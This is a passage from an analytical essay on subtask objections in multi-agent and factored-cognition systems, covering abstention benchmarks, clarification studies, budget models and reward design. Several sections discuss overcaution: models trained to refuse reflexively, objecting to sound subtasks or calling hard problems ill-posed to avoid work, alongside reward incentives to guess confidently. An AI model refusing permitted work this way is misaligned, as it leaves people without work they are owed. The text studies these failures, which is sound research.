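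To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects reasoning training concentrates on. Letting one of them think for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, made its answers more accurate but left abstention no better on one set of mathematics problems and worse on another.

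The models often expressed doubts in their working that they left out of the final answer. A user who can open the working might find these doubts. A parent call usually receives only the final answer, so in a tree of calls the doubts would be lost unless the harness passed them on.

Tülu 3, an open series of models, includes a published copy from each stage of training, which shows roughly where abstention suffers. Abstention mostly improved during training on examples and on people's preferences, then fell when reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. Such a reward gives no credit for saying that a question has no answer. The early improvement did not extend to questions with missing context, on which abstention dropped sharply at the first stage.

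This exception matters for factored cognition because child calls are especially likely to receive a question without its context. The researchers likewise removed the context in three of their test sets by deleting everything before the final question.

These results again concern users. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates don't describe current models. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised the abstention rate for both ordinary and reasoning models, without causing many more needless abstentions. A harness could put the same instructions in every child's workspace.

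### Builders and architects in Minecraft

People who follow instructions don't always ask when something is ambiguous either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compares people with language models in a building game that resembles delegation. An architect can see the target structure but can't place blocks, so a builder places them and has to rely on the architect's messages to know what to build.

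The 100 dialogues contain 182 clarification questions, such as "what color blocks?", and 218 questions that ask for confirmation, such as "like that?" Annotators marked 40 phrases that could refer to more than one thing, but only one of these was even loosely related to a later clarification question. Many of the ambiguities were harmless, such as what exactly "that" refers to in "that's perfect". People asked mainly about details the architect had left out, such as colour or orientation.

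Guessing sometimes made extra work for the builders. In one dialogue, the architect wanted blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder guessed wrong about which block that was and had to redo the work. When the researchers gave a model the same dialogue up to that point, its reply was a question about which of two readings the architect meant.

Sixteen of the 40 phrases referred ambiguously to objects in the game, such as "the red end" of a structure with two red ends. The human builders asked about none of these at the time. Llama 3.3 70B asked about five and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 asked about three. The older Llama 2 13B asked about none, but it asked about three after the researchers added a worked example of step-by-step thinking to its prompt.

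The comparison favours the models, because their instructions required them to include a question if anything was unclear, and their reply format had a field for it. The worked example also showed a builder asking a question, so a model may have copied the question without the reasoning behind it. One person judged whether the questions were relevant.

Madge and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models ask more questions, which seems to contradict *AbstentionBench*. Part of the conflict comes from how they classify the models. They group Llama 3.3 70B, which asked the most questions, with the reasoning models, while *AbstentionBench* uses it as a non-reasoning baseline. The rest of their evidence also points towards reasoning increasing questions. The small DeepSeek-R1 asked 354, against 276 for Llama 2 13B, and prompts for step-by-step thinking raised Llama 2's total to 303 or 327.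 But these totals include irrelevant questions, so they don't measure the same thing as abstention on unanswerable ones.

An architect resembles a parent call more than a user does, because the architect divides up the work and knows what each piece is for. But the architect also watches the builder and can correct a mistake within seconds, while a parent call normally receives nothing until the child returns. Guessing first and checking afterwards suited these builders, but it would therefore be riskier for a child call.

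### Removing goals, context and constraints

Newer models working as agents with tools also rarely ask clarifying questions. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes seven versions of each of 48 practical computer tasks. One version is complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing.

For example, one task was to count the lines in a file. With an ambiguous goal, the agent was told to produce "a suitable summary" of the file, and with no goal, it was given the file's name but not told what to do with it. Another task was to produce a sales report. With ambiguous context, the agent could not tell which data source was authoritative, and with missing context, it also had no instructions for submitting the report. A third task was to schedule a meeting without opening certain protected files. In the ambiguous version, the ban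 covered only clearly secret material, while the tool descriptions presented the protected files as useful for the submission. The last version had no ban.

Huang and colleagues tested five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). They ran every combination three times on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if it completed the task and met all the constraints in the complete version, including any the agent had not seen.

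Nobody replied when an agent asked for clarification. To estimate what a reply would have been worth, the researchers replaced the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. Let C be 1 if a run asked and 0 if it didn't, J be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F be that average success rate. The estimated gain is the mean of

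C × (F − J)

A run that didn't ask contributes nothing, however much it needed help. The table gives the results as percentages of runs.

| Version of the task | Asked | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2 | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 31.8 | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
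| Context ambiguous | 11.7 | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 15.6 | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8 | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 4.9 | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Agents asked in about 14% of the runs with incomplete instructions. They asked most often when they had no goal, but even then about two runs in three contained no request. Some agents stopped work without asking. When GLM-5.3 ran in Codex without a goal, 112 runs broke no rules but left the task unfinished, and only 55 of them included a request.

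These figures count only explicit requests for information or permission. An agent that flagged a problem without asking for anything counted as not asking, so including flags would raise the rates by an unknown amount.

### Rules the agent never saw

Asking questions raised estimated success least when constraints were ambiguous or missing, by about three percentage points in each case. When constraints were missing, agents completed tasks slightly more often than they completed the full versions, but every completion broke the hidden rules. Replies to agents' questions were estimated to raise compliance on these tasks from 4.7% to 9.4%. With ambiguous constraints, compliance rose from 46.6% to 50.8%.

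The gains were small because so few agents asked. When a task was missing constraints, an estimated 65% of the runs in which the agent asked would have succeeded with full information. But agents asked in only 4% of the failures on these tasks that full information could have fixed. When the goal was missing, they asked in 37% of such failures.

Some of these failures to object reflect missing information rather than reluctance. In the scheduling task, the version without constraints told the agent to use any validation material that looked useful, and the tool descriptions no longer said that the files were private, so little in the agent's workspace suggested a missing rule. The child that was asked how many buses can park at the depot is in a similar position. Parent calls need to pass on any rule that their children are supposed to follow.

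### The effect of the harness

How often a model asked questions depended heavily on its harness, the program that runs it. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. The five models' averages ranged from 6.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 18.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Individual pairings of model and harness differed more than the averages did. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs in NullClaw and 3% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw (19.4%) than in NullClaw (10.5%). A developer therefore can't assume that a model's readiness to object in one harness will hold in another. Huang and colleagues did not isolate which features of the harnesses caused these differences, so the results don't show how to design a return channel that models will use.

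NullClaw's agents also asked questions more often than the others when the instructions were complete, by about six percentage points, so some of their questions were probably unnecessary. Across all harnesses, about one in six of the runs in which an agent asked about ambiguous context succeeded without a reply. Even so, NullClaw had the highest estimated success rate once the researchers allowed for replies, at 36.0% against 29.6% for Codex, which had been ahead without replies.

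The estimates probably overstate what asking would achieve. They assume that a reply restores everything the researchers removed, even if the agent asked about only part of it, and that the rest of the run goes as well as if the agent had known from the start. They also don't account for any rules the agent broke before it asked.

These agents were working for a user or an unspecified "controller". Developers now use these kinds of models and harnesses for subagents, so a reasonable first guess is that child calls also rarely ask questions. The estimated gains are less likely to apply to child calls, because a user presumably knows the goal of their own task, while a parent call may have lost the missing detail or never had it.

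### Failures between agents

Most evidence about agents that receive work from other agents comes from studies of failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) audited seven frameworks in which several language-model agents work together. Its failure categories come from a close analysis of 150 records of runs, and the full collection has more than 1,600. According to *ToMAS* (2026), a test of how well agents track what other agents know, the audit mainly showed that most failures come from faulty specifications and poor coordination, and fewer from weaknesses in the underlying models.

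One of the audit's 14 types of failure is going ahead with an unclear task without asking for clarification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts its share at 6.8%, which is part of the 32.3% for all misalignment between agents. The paper presents these percentages as results for its own agents, but at least three of its other percentages match figures that Cemri and colleagues published, so 6.8% is probably the audit's figure too.

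The 6.8% is a share of all failures, not of the cases where an agent should have asked, so it leaves out agents that didn't ask but guessed correctly. It may also understate the harm from not asking, because a wrong guess early in a run can look like a different failure later. For example, an agent that misreads its task and works on the wrong thing could count as having drifted off the task, a category that makes up 7.4% of failures.

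Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, examined 824 execution logs and sorted the errors in messages that hand work from one agent to another into four types. Missing details made up 29.1% of the errors, references that changed meaning between agents 27.3%, wrong or garbled intermediate results 36.8%, and tasks given to an agent with the wrong skills 6.8%. The first two types correspond roughly to missing inputs and ambiguity, so the receiving agent could in principle have questioned more than half of the faulty messages.

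Lin and colleagues added a separate model that reads each message, decides whether something needs clarifying, and chooses which agent to ask and what to ask, rather than relying on the receiving agent to ask for clarification. This raised accuracy by up to 4.69% on five sets of tasks. The result suggests that questions between agents can be useful, but it doesn't show that ordinary child calls would ask them. A separate checker could still suit factored cognition, since it can look for faults without also having to produce an answer.

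The agents in both studies interacted with each other, not with a user, but teammates with different roles aren't always parent and child. PORCHESTRA's subagents did send requests to a parent, though they had also seen the user's original task and had instructions on when to ask.

None of these studies puts ill-posed subtasks in a decomposition tree and varies what the children can return. To test this, researchers could take trees whose root questions have known answers and replace some subtasks with versions that are ambiguous, incomplete, unanswerable or based on a false premise. Each child would see only its own subtask. Some children could return only an answer, while others could also return a flag, a counter-question or a reformulation. The researchers would compare how often children objected to faulty and to sound subtasks, and how often the root call reached the right answer.

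## What objections cost in budget and depth

An objection can save work by stopping a child from answering the wrong question, but it also uses budget, because the child has to write it and the parent has to read it and repair the subtask. A small model roughly compares the work saved with the budget used. The model isn't from a published source, and its rates and budget figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

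Suppose each call makes three child calls, down to four levels below the root. The number of calls is

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121

Each call uses one unit of budget. On average, 12 of the 120 subtasks (10%) are ill-posed. Suppose also that children eventually detect every defect, and that rewording a subtask once always repairs it.

### Early and late flags

Suppose a flag and its repair together use half a unit if the child flags as soon as it reads the subtask. Twelve such flags and repairs use 6 units, or about 5% of the original 121.

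Now suppose the child notices the defect only after its subcalls have returned and their answers don't fit together. The parent rewords the subtask and the whole subtree runs again. Let T(k) be the expected cost of a call with k levels below it, including everything on those levels. A call at the bottom costs T(0) = 1. Any other call costs one unit itself, and each of its three children runs once, with a 10% chance of a second run:

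T(k) = 1 + 3(1.1)T(k − 1)

This gives 4.3 units for T(1), 15.2 for T(2), 51.1 for T(3) and 169.7 for T(4). The tree now uses about 170 units, 40% more than it would without defects. Adding half a unit for each flag and repair would bring the total to about 177.

Late flags add a larger share to the budget in deeper trees, because each level adds another chance that the calls at the bottom will have to run again. A tree with eight levels below the root has 9,841 calls. Late flags would more than double the budget it needs, to about 20,200 units, while early flags would still add only 5%.

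In this model, a tree uses the least budget, 121 units, when no subcall objects. That tree contains about 12 answers to faulty questions, so low budget use alone doesn't show that a system handles ill-posed subtasks well.

### How much work late information wastes

Assuming that the whole subtree must be run again may be too pessimistic, since some of the first run may still be useful. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, using 84 agent tasks with details missing from the instructions. They supplied those details at different points in the run, set by the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. They then counted how many of the agent's actions before that point did not appear in the runs with full instructions.

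On simulated office tasks, this measure of waste was zero when the information arrived 10% of the way through and 21.7% when it arrived at 90%. On shorter tasks that involved using software tools, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%, though at the 10% mark the agent had taken only one or two actions. If a late flag wastes 21.7% of a subtree's work, the recurrence becomes

T(k) = 1 + 3(1 + 0.1 × 0.217)T(k − 1)

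and the tree costs about 131 units, or 8% more than without defects. At 52.9% it costs about 145 units, or 20% more. Early flags remain cheaper, but by less than the first calculation suggested. The agents in these tests worked alone for a user, and Gulati and colleagues treat their measure as an upper limit, because an action can be useful even if a fully informed agent would not have taken it.

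Information can also arrive too late to help. When the goal was missing from the tool-use tasks, agents that learned it at the 10% mark succeeded at least once in three attempts on 78% of tasks. This fell to 44% at the halfway point and 39% at the 70% mark, about the same as the 40% for agents that never learned it. In software repair, however, agents that learned of a missing constraint at the 90% mark succeeded on 68% of tasks, compared with 56% for those that never did. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

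Models don't necessarily ask questions early. Gulati and colleagues gave three models a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it in 23%, with its first question coming on average 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never used it. Newer models may behave differently, but a designer who wants early flags should probably require subcalls to check the subtask first.

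### Limits on asking again

A parent that distrusts its children might run every subtask twice, whether or not anyone has flagged it. Each call then makes six child calls instead of three, and the tree grows to

1 + 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,555 calls

Three runs per subtask would take 7,381 calls. Even with a limit of two attempts per subtask, the tree could require almost 13 times as many calls as planned, because the attempts multiply from level to level.

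A limit on each subtree's total budget caps what the whole tree can use, however often calls deeper down ask again. Under Ought's rule, which caps what each child may use, the root call could give each first-level child 44 units, 10% more than the 40 it would normally need. The whole tree could then use at most 133 units. A child might run out before it had an answer, so it would need a way to return partial work.

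Deng and colleagues limit the time and the number of rounds of work for each subtask. A subtask that reaches a limit returns its supported findings and a list of what is missing. In PORCHESTRA, a subagent that uses up its steps pauses and reports this to the orchestrator, which can extend its budget.

Repeated checking can be expensive even without a large tree. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work with data, tested a harness that condensed the agent's memory as it worked. The study reports that with this feature, GPT-5.5 got stuck in loops re-verifying its results, and its cost per task rose from $0.34 to $2.67. Adding delegation raised the cost to $5.27.

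Late objections can still be worth the extra computation. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of web-research agents in which reviewers can challenge a proposed answer and make the orchestrator reopen the search. On 830 questions, the team scored 82.6% with its system of checks and 5.9 points less without it. Three runs without the checks together used 69% as many tokens as one run with them, so the checks more than quadrupled the tokens used per run. The extra tokens cover the reviewers' work and a compulsory search for alternative answers as well as the challenges.

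Yoon and colleagues also set limits to keep the checks from continuing forever. The team can use at most 16 subagents per question. By default, it waits up to 300 seconds for missing checks, after which it may answer without them. If the final answer fails a last check, the orchestrator gets one more turn.

### When one rewording is not enough

The model also assumes that the first repair always works. Lin and colleagues report that, in faulty messages between agents, a single clarification resolved 82.5% of missing details but only 58.3% of references that had changed meaning, the error type closest to ambiguity. They count an error as resolved if their checker does not request another clarification, so these figures include any errors the checker missed the second time.

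Suppose each rewording works 58.3% of the time. If children flag faulty subtasks as soon as they read them, the first round of repairs uses 6 units and leaves about five faulty subtasks. A second round uses another 2.5 units and leaves about two. Continuing until every subtask is sound takes 10.3 units on average, or 8.5% of the original budget. If children flag only after their subtrees have run, the whole run takes about 213 units, 76% more than a run without defects.

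A parent therefore has enough budget to reword a subtask two or three times if the flags come early. Another attempt is much harder to justify after a large subtree has run in full. The calculation probably overestimates the value of repeated attempts, since a parent that has reworded a subtask badly once may misunderstand the problem and reword it badly again.

### Defects with a common cause

Defects may also occur together, because a parent that misunderstands its own task could write three bad subtasks at once. Samway and colleagues saw a similar pattern when one overwritten file led several workers to ask the same question.

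Suppose each of the 40 calls that have children has a 10% chance of wording all three of its subtasks badly, and otherwise makes no mistakes. There are still 12 ill-posed subtasks on average, and with late flags the tree still uses an average of 170 units, but the total for any particular tree is less predictable. The chance that all three first-level subtrees need a second run rises from 0.1% to 10%, so a budget based on the average would be too small more often. If the parent corrects all three subtasks after the first flag, early flags use an average total of 2 units instead of 6.

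A defect can also spread downwards. Suppose a first-level child accepts a question that assumes the 2019 charger upgrade took place, and passes that assumption to all 39 calls below it. If each of those calls flags the problem, the flags use 19.5 units without fixing it. The first-level child could have prevented this by raising one flag, which uses half a unit.

### How far a question travels

A counter-question can cost more than a flag if the parent can't answer it. Let q be the chance that any given call can answer, and suppose the child is k levels below the root. The question always reaches the parent. It reaches the call above that with probability 1 − q, the next with probability (1 − q)², and so on. The expected number of levels it climbs is

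1 + (1 − q) + … + (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − q)ᵏ) / q

If a subcall has k = 4 calls above it, and each can answer its question with probability q = 0.5, the question climbs 1.875 levels on average. The reply comes back down through the same levels, so one question produces 3.75 messages on average. In 6.25% of cases even the root call can't answer, and the question goes to the user. If q is only 0.1, the question climbs 3.4 levels on average, and about two questions in three reach the user.

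Suppose passing a question up one level and its reply back down uses half a unit. With q = 0.5, a question from the lowest level uses 0.94 units, almost as much as the work it is about. If the children with the 12 ill-posed subtasks all ask questions instead of raising flags, the total is about 10.8 units. Calls at the lowest level are also the most likely to need help from above, because they have no levels left for subcalls.

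In practice, q will depend on the question. The estimate is more accurate for questions that several calls each have a separate chance of answering than for questions about facts missing from the whole system.

How long the user waits depends on the slowest chain of dependent steps, not on the number of messages. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures total running time by this chain, called the critical path. Suppose one child at the bus depot asks its parent a question and takes three minutes, including the wait for a reply, while another needs five minutes to find the power draw of a bus. The question uses budget but adds no time to the whole task. It would add time if the child that asked were the slower of the two.

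### The price of reading instead

A child that reads the workspaces above it, as Ought's reflection command allows, avoids these messages but has to process more text. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, give the cost of one step by a language model as

C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O

Here R is the number of tokens the model rereads from a cache, W the number of new tokens the provider stores in the cache, U the number of new tokens it doesn't store, and O the number of tokens the model writes. Each p is the price per token of the corresponding kind. The model keeps no state between steps, so the harness has to resend the whole context at each step. In the longest sessions Park and colleagues studied, rereading made up 53% of the cost in one group of records and 73% in another.

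Suppose a lowest-level child has four workspaces above it, each 2,000 tokens long. At the prices Park and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5, adding all four to its context costs 4.4 cents, and rereading them costs another 0.18 cents at each later step. If the child instead sends a subcall to read them and report back in one line, the reading costs 3.5 cents and the child's context stays short.

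Asking the parent is cheaper than either if the exchange is brief. A 100-token question and a 100-token reply together cost about 0.6 cents, assuming parent and child each reread 2,000 tokens from the cache. Passing the question up all four levels costs about 2.6 cents. But if the parent writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before it replies, that adds 4.4 cents. Reading workspaces is therefore most attractive when parents are slow or expensive to consult, or when the answer is probably in the parent's workspace.

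### When an objection is worth its cost

Let d be the chance that the subtask is defective, S the amount of work a defect would waste, and c the cost of objecting. The child should object when

d × S > c

A first-level child has a subtree of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 calls. If a flag uses half a unit of work, the child should object when the chance of a defect is above 0.5/40, or 1.25%. A lowest-level child can waste only one unit, so its break-even point is 50%. The last column shows the same calculation for a counter-question that may have to go up several levels, with q = 0.5.

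| Level of the child | Work at stake | Break-even for a flag | Break-even for a counter-question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (just below the root) | 40 units | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 2 | 13 units | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 4 units | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| 4 (lowest) | 1 unit | 50% | 94% |

On average, 10% of subtasks are ill-posed. Children on the first two levels should therefore confirm a subtask with the parent unless reading it makes them unusually confident that it is sound. There are only 12 such children, so this would use 6 units of the budget if they all did it. On the lower two levels, children should object only if they see a sign of a problem.

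These figures count only wasted work, but a wrong answer from the lowest level can do much more damage. If the false figure for the 2019 upgrade forced a rerun of the whole tree, it would waste 121 units, so the child should object if it estimated even a 0.4% chance of a defect. The council would lose still more by buying 40 buses when it can charge only 24, but someone would have to express that loss in units of budget before a call could include it in the calculation.

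*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a general version of the rule to agents that can question a user. For each possible question, a model estimates how good its best action would be on average after hearing the reply, and subtracts how good its best action is now. The difference is the question's value. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking. The simpler rule above is the special case where the reply always reveals whether there is a defect and the repair always works. If a repair works only half the time, all the break-even points double, and a lowest-level child should never object just to save its own work.

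Dong and colleagues compared their method with alternatives such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking whenever confidence falls below a threshold. They tuned the alternatives by hand for each setting, but their method still matched or beat the best of them in 18 of 20 conditions. A single threshold can fail in the tree because a first-level child should raise a flag unless it is at least 98.75% confident, while 50% is enough at the lowest level.

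However, many child calls would not have enough budget for the full calculation. With three candidate questions and two possible replies to each, the model has to revise its estimates six times before it decides whether to ask. The penalty for asking in the experiments covers the user's effort but not this extra computation. A child with a one-unit subtask needs a simpler rule, such as raising a flag only when it can name the defect.

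People seem to weigh similar considerations. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 118 people rate how likely they were to act or ask in response to instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" Participants rated themselves about 20 points more likely to ask, on a 100-point scale, when there were two possible actions instead of one, but a third option did not increase this further. They were also 4.5 points more likely to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

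In another experiment, 125 people chose how to answer questions such as "What drinks do you have?" When they were unsure what a customer wanted, they were more likely to ask a clarifying question if there were eight options, and more likely to list them all if there were four. Similarly, a subcall that has already found both of the depot's capacities has only two answers to list, so returning both uses less budget than asking.

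### Costs of each kind of objection

Calls are only one of the costs. The table compares the main designs, assuming the parent can resolve the problem itself.

| What the child returns | Extra calls | Waiting time | Extra context | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | A repair by the parent and a new child call | The repair, then a fresh start | The parent reads the reason | None, unless the child leaves notes |
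| Counter-question, then a new child | A reply by the parent and a new child call | The reply, then a fresh start | The new child reads the reply as well as the subtask | Any notes from the first child |
| Counter-question, same child resumes | A reply by the parent | The reply | The child rereads its history | The child's full history until the reply arrives |
| Declared reformulation | None | None | The parent reads the new question with its answer | None |
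| Proposed reformulation | A decision by the parent | The decision | The parent reads the proposal | The child's full history until the decision |

A new child call uses more of the budget than it appears to when it needs long instructions. *Agent Capsules* (2026) points out that a system spends tokens on the instructions and shared context again whenever it starts an agent, and also waits a fixed time for the call to begin producing text. Resuming the same child avoids repeating its work, but its history may be longer than a new child's instructions.

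The table leaves out the work that a child wastes if it declares a reformulation the parent didn't need.

If calls are resumable, the system might have to store the histories of four unfinished calls to pass one question from the lowest level to the root. This is a small burden if the histories are short text files, but a much larger one if human workers have to remember the details.

### Who pays

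Under Ought's rule, everything a child uses ultimately comes out of the parent's budget. A harness can still deduct the half-unit for an objection either from the child's allowance or separately from the parent's budget. The choice affects behaviour only if instructions or training lead calls to save budget.

If an objection comes out of the child's budget, the child has a reason not to object without good cause. But an objection would use half the budget of a lowest-level child with one unit, compared with only 1.25% of a first-level child's. If the parent replied that the subtask was fine, the lowest-level child wouldn't have enough left to answer it, so it might do better to guess than to object. The rule therefore discourages objections most at the bottom of the tree, and gives parents little reason to word their subtasks carefully.

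If objections come out of the parent's budget, the parent has a reason to write clear subtasks. But objecting then uses none of the child's budget, so the child may object over a slight doubt or to avoid hard work. If all 120 children objected, they would use 60 units, which is more than the 49 extra units that late flags use in the original model. The parent could also save budget by telling its children never to object.

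Some evidence suggests that reasoning by the parent is a better use of the budget than reasoning by the subagents. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) compares the effects of letting each reason at length before acting. Reasoning by the parent added only 0.6 seconds per question on average, because it then delegated fewer subtasks. Reasoning by the subagents added 6.1 seconds and did not reduce the number of subtasks. These tests didn't involve objections, but they suggest that a parent should think about the wording of subtasks before delegating them, instead of relying on the subagents to find faults.

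Another possibility is to deduct budget from whichever call was at fault. The parent would lose budget if it changed the subtask after an objection, and the child would lose budget if the subtask turned out to be sound. This rewards careful wording and useful objections, but the parent can avoid the deduction by rejecting every objection. An independent call could settle the dispute, but it would use one unit, twice the amount at stake. The harness could instead check one dispute in ten, which would use an average of 0.1 units per dispute, and make a larger deduction when it found that the parent had rejected a valid objection.

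The simplest arrangement may be a separate reserve for objections, so that raising a flag doesn't use up the budget a child needs to answer. In the model, a reserve of 10 units would cover 20 early flags. If defects are independent, fewer than 1% of trees would contain more than 20 ill-posed subtasks. Unnecessary flags would use up the reserve faster, and once it was empty, children would have to answer as well as they could and note any doubts.

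The harness also needs to record when a child raises a flag and how much of its budget it has used by then. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) distinguishes the tokens in an agent's exchange with its caller from those it uses internally, which the caller doesn't see. A ten-word flag may come from a child that stopped after reading the subtask or from one that ran 40 calls first. If both flags incur the same half-unit deduction, that deduction gives a child no reason to flag early.

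## Training useful objections without reflexive refusal

Instructions and budget rules only work if the child tends to follow them, and training can change how it tends to behave. In reinforcement learning, developers run a model on many subtasks, score what it returns, and adjust it so that high-scoring returns become more likely. The child learns to always answer if objections never score well, but if they score well too easily, it learns reflexive refusal, objecting to well-posed subtasks because an objection is safer or takes less work than an answer.

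### When a flag pays better than an answer

The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer, −L for a wrong one and r for a flag. A child with a chance p of being right earns p − (1 − p)L on average if it answers. This is more than r when

p > (r + L) / (1 + L)

With r = 0.2 and L = 1, the child should answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.6. C. K. Chow's reject rule, from early work on pattern-recognition machines, has the same form: a machine should decline to classify an item if its chance of error exceeds the penalty for declining divided by the penalty for an error. Here a flag scores 0.8 less than a correct answer and an error scores 2 less, so the child should flag when its chance of error is above 0.4.

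Many tests and training schemes give no credit for abstaining and no penalty for errors. This makes r and L zero, so the threshold is also zero and any guess with some chance of being right beats a flag. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to students guessing in a hard exam. They want developers to change how existing tests are scored, because adding new tests for false statements would leave the old incentive in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings can also discourage doubt. Training children on their parents' ratings could do the same, since a parent that needs a figure might well rate "800 kW" above a flag.

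A positive reward r for flagging removes the incentive to guess, but it is the same whether the subtask is hard or ill-posed. Suppose a child has an even chance of finding the depot's electrical supply in a long file. Its expected reward is 0 for answering and 0.2 for flagging, so it flags a question that only needs a better search. The parent may then reword a sound subtask.

Separate labels for not knowing the answer and for objecting to the subtask would help. "I don't know" could earn 0.2 on any subtask, while "ill-posed" could earn 1 if the subtask is defective and −1 if it is sound. If d is the probability that the subtask is defective, "ill-posed" earns 2d − 1 on average, which beats "I don't know" only when d is above 0.6. But developers would have to know which training subtasks are defective.

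The threshold also depends on the child's estimate of p. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares training a model to abstain with selecting answers by calibrated confidence, and points out that a confident answer need not be correct. The child that replied "60 buses", for example, had no reason to doubt its answer. The scoring can also be wrong, because an exact-match test rejects valid answers missing from its list. A child that keeps losing a point for "1.2 MW" because the list has only "1,200 kW" will learn to flag questions it can answer.

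### Paying for abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two small open models on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the rule above with r = 0 and L = 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5. For comparison, they also trained models with a reward of −1 for both abstaining and wrong answers.

The training method samples several responses to each question and compares each score with the group's average. If one response abstains and another gives a false answer, the two-value reward scores both at −1, so training doesn't favor abstaining over answering falsely. Abstention soon fell almost to zero under that reward. The three-value reward prevented this, but it also discouraged abstaining whenever another response in the group was correct.

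On questions that came with search results, training with the three-value reward cut Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. With the two-value reward, the model answered 60.3% correctly and 39.5% incorrectly. A parent that used the three-value model instead of the two-value one would therefore get about four fewer correct answers per hundred questions and about twenty fewer wrong ones.

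Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining. The table shows the results on the same questions, alongside the threshold the formula gives for each reward.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rose with the reward, as the formula predicts. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 increased abstention by 8.6 points and reduced correct answers by only 1.1 points. The next increase raised abstention by 9.7 points and reduced correct answers by 6.1, so most of the extra abstentions replaced answers that would have been right.

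Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 for abstaining because it gives the highest score, which they define as correct answers minus wrong ones. But that score also counts an abstention as 0. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would have scored higher, 51.6 to 49.2. A developer should therefore set the reward r according to what a flag is worth to the parent, which depends on whether the parent can act on it.

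Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model a reward of 1 for abstaining on questions it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. This lowered its score from 37.2 to 32.7. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model's knowledge changed. A label that marks a subtask as ill-posed should stay accurate longer, because the defect doesn't depend on the model's knowledge.

### Planting unanswerable problems

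Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied problems with deliberately planted defects. They first measured the effect of ordinary reinforcement training on answerable mathematics. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied "I don't know" to 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. The other three models they tested also got worse.

They then had another model, o3-mini, spoil some of the training problems, for example by deleting a key number, making a condition vague or removing the question. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a sound problem, 1 for "I don't know" on a spoiled one, and 0 otherwise. When spoiled problems made up 10% of the training set, three of the four models said "I don't know" to 79–85% of the unanswerable word problems. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, did so for only 4%, and improved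 substantially only when the share of spoiled problems rose to 30%.

Accuracy on sound problems mostly fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, and by up to 10 on one set of 40 competition problems. It fell further when the share of spoiled problems was larger. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on sound problems was 25% when half the problems were spoiled, compared with 36% when none were.

The reward itself may explain part of this loss. Let d be the chance that a problem is spoiled and p the chance that the model would solve it if it were sound. An answer earns (1 − d)p on average and "I don't know" earns d, so refusing pays better when

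p < d / (1 − d)

If 10% of problems are spoiled, a model that can't tell them from sound ones should refuse any problem it would solve less than 11% of the time. The cut-off rises to 43% when 30% are spoiled, and to 100% when half are, so the model then loses nothing by refusing everything. A model with some ability to spot defects will do better, but on a hard problem even a slight suspicion is enough to make refusing worthwhile. The reward therefore pushes models towards calling hard problems ill-posed.

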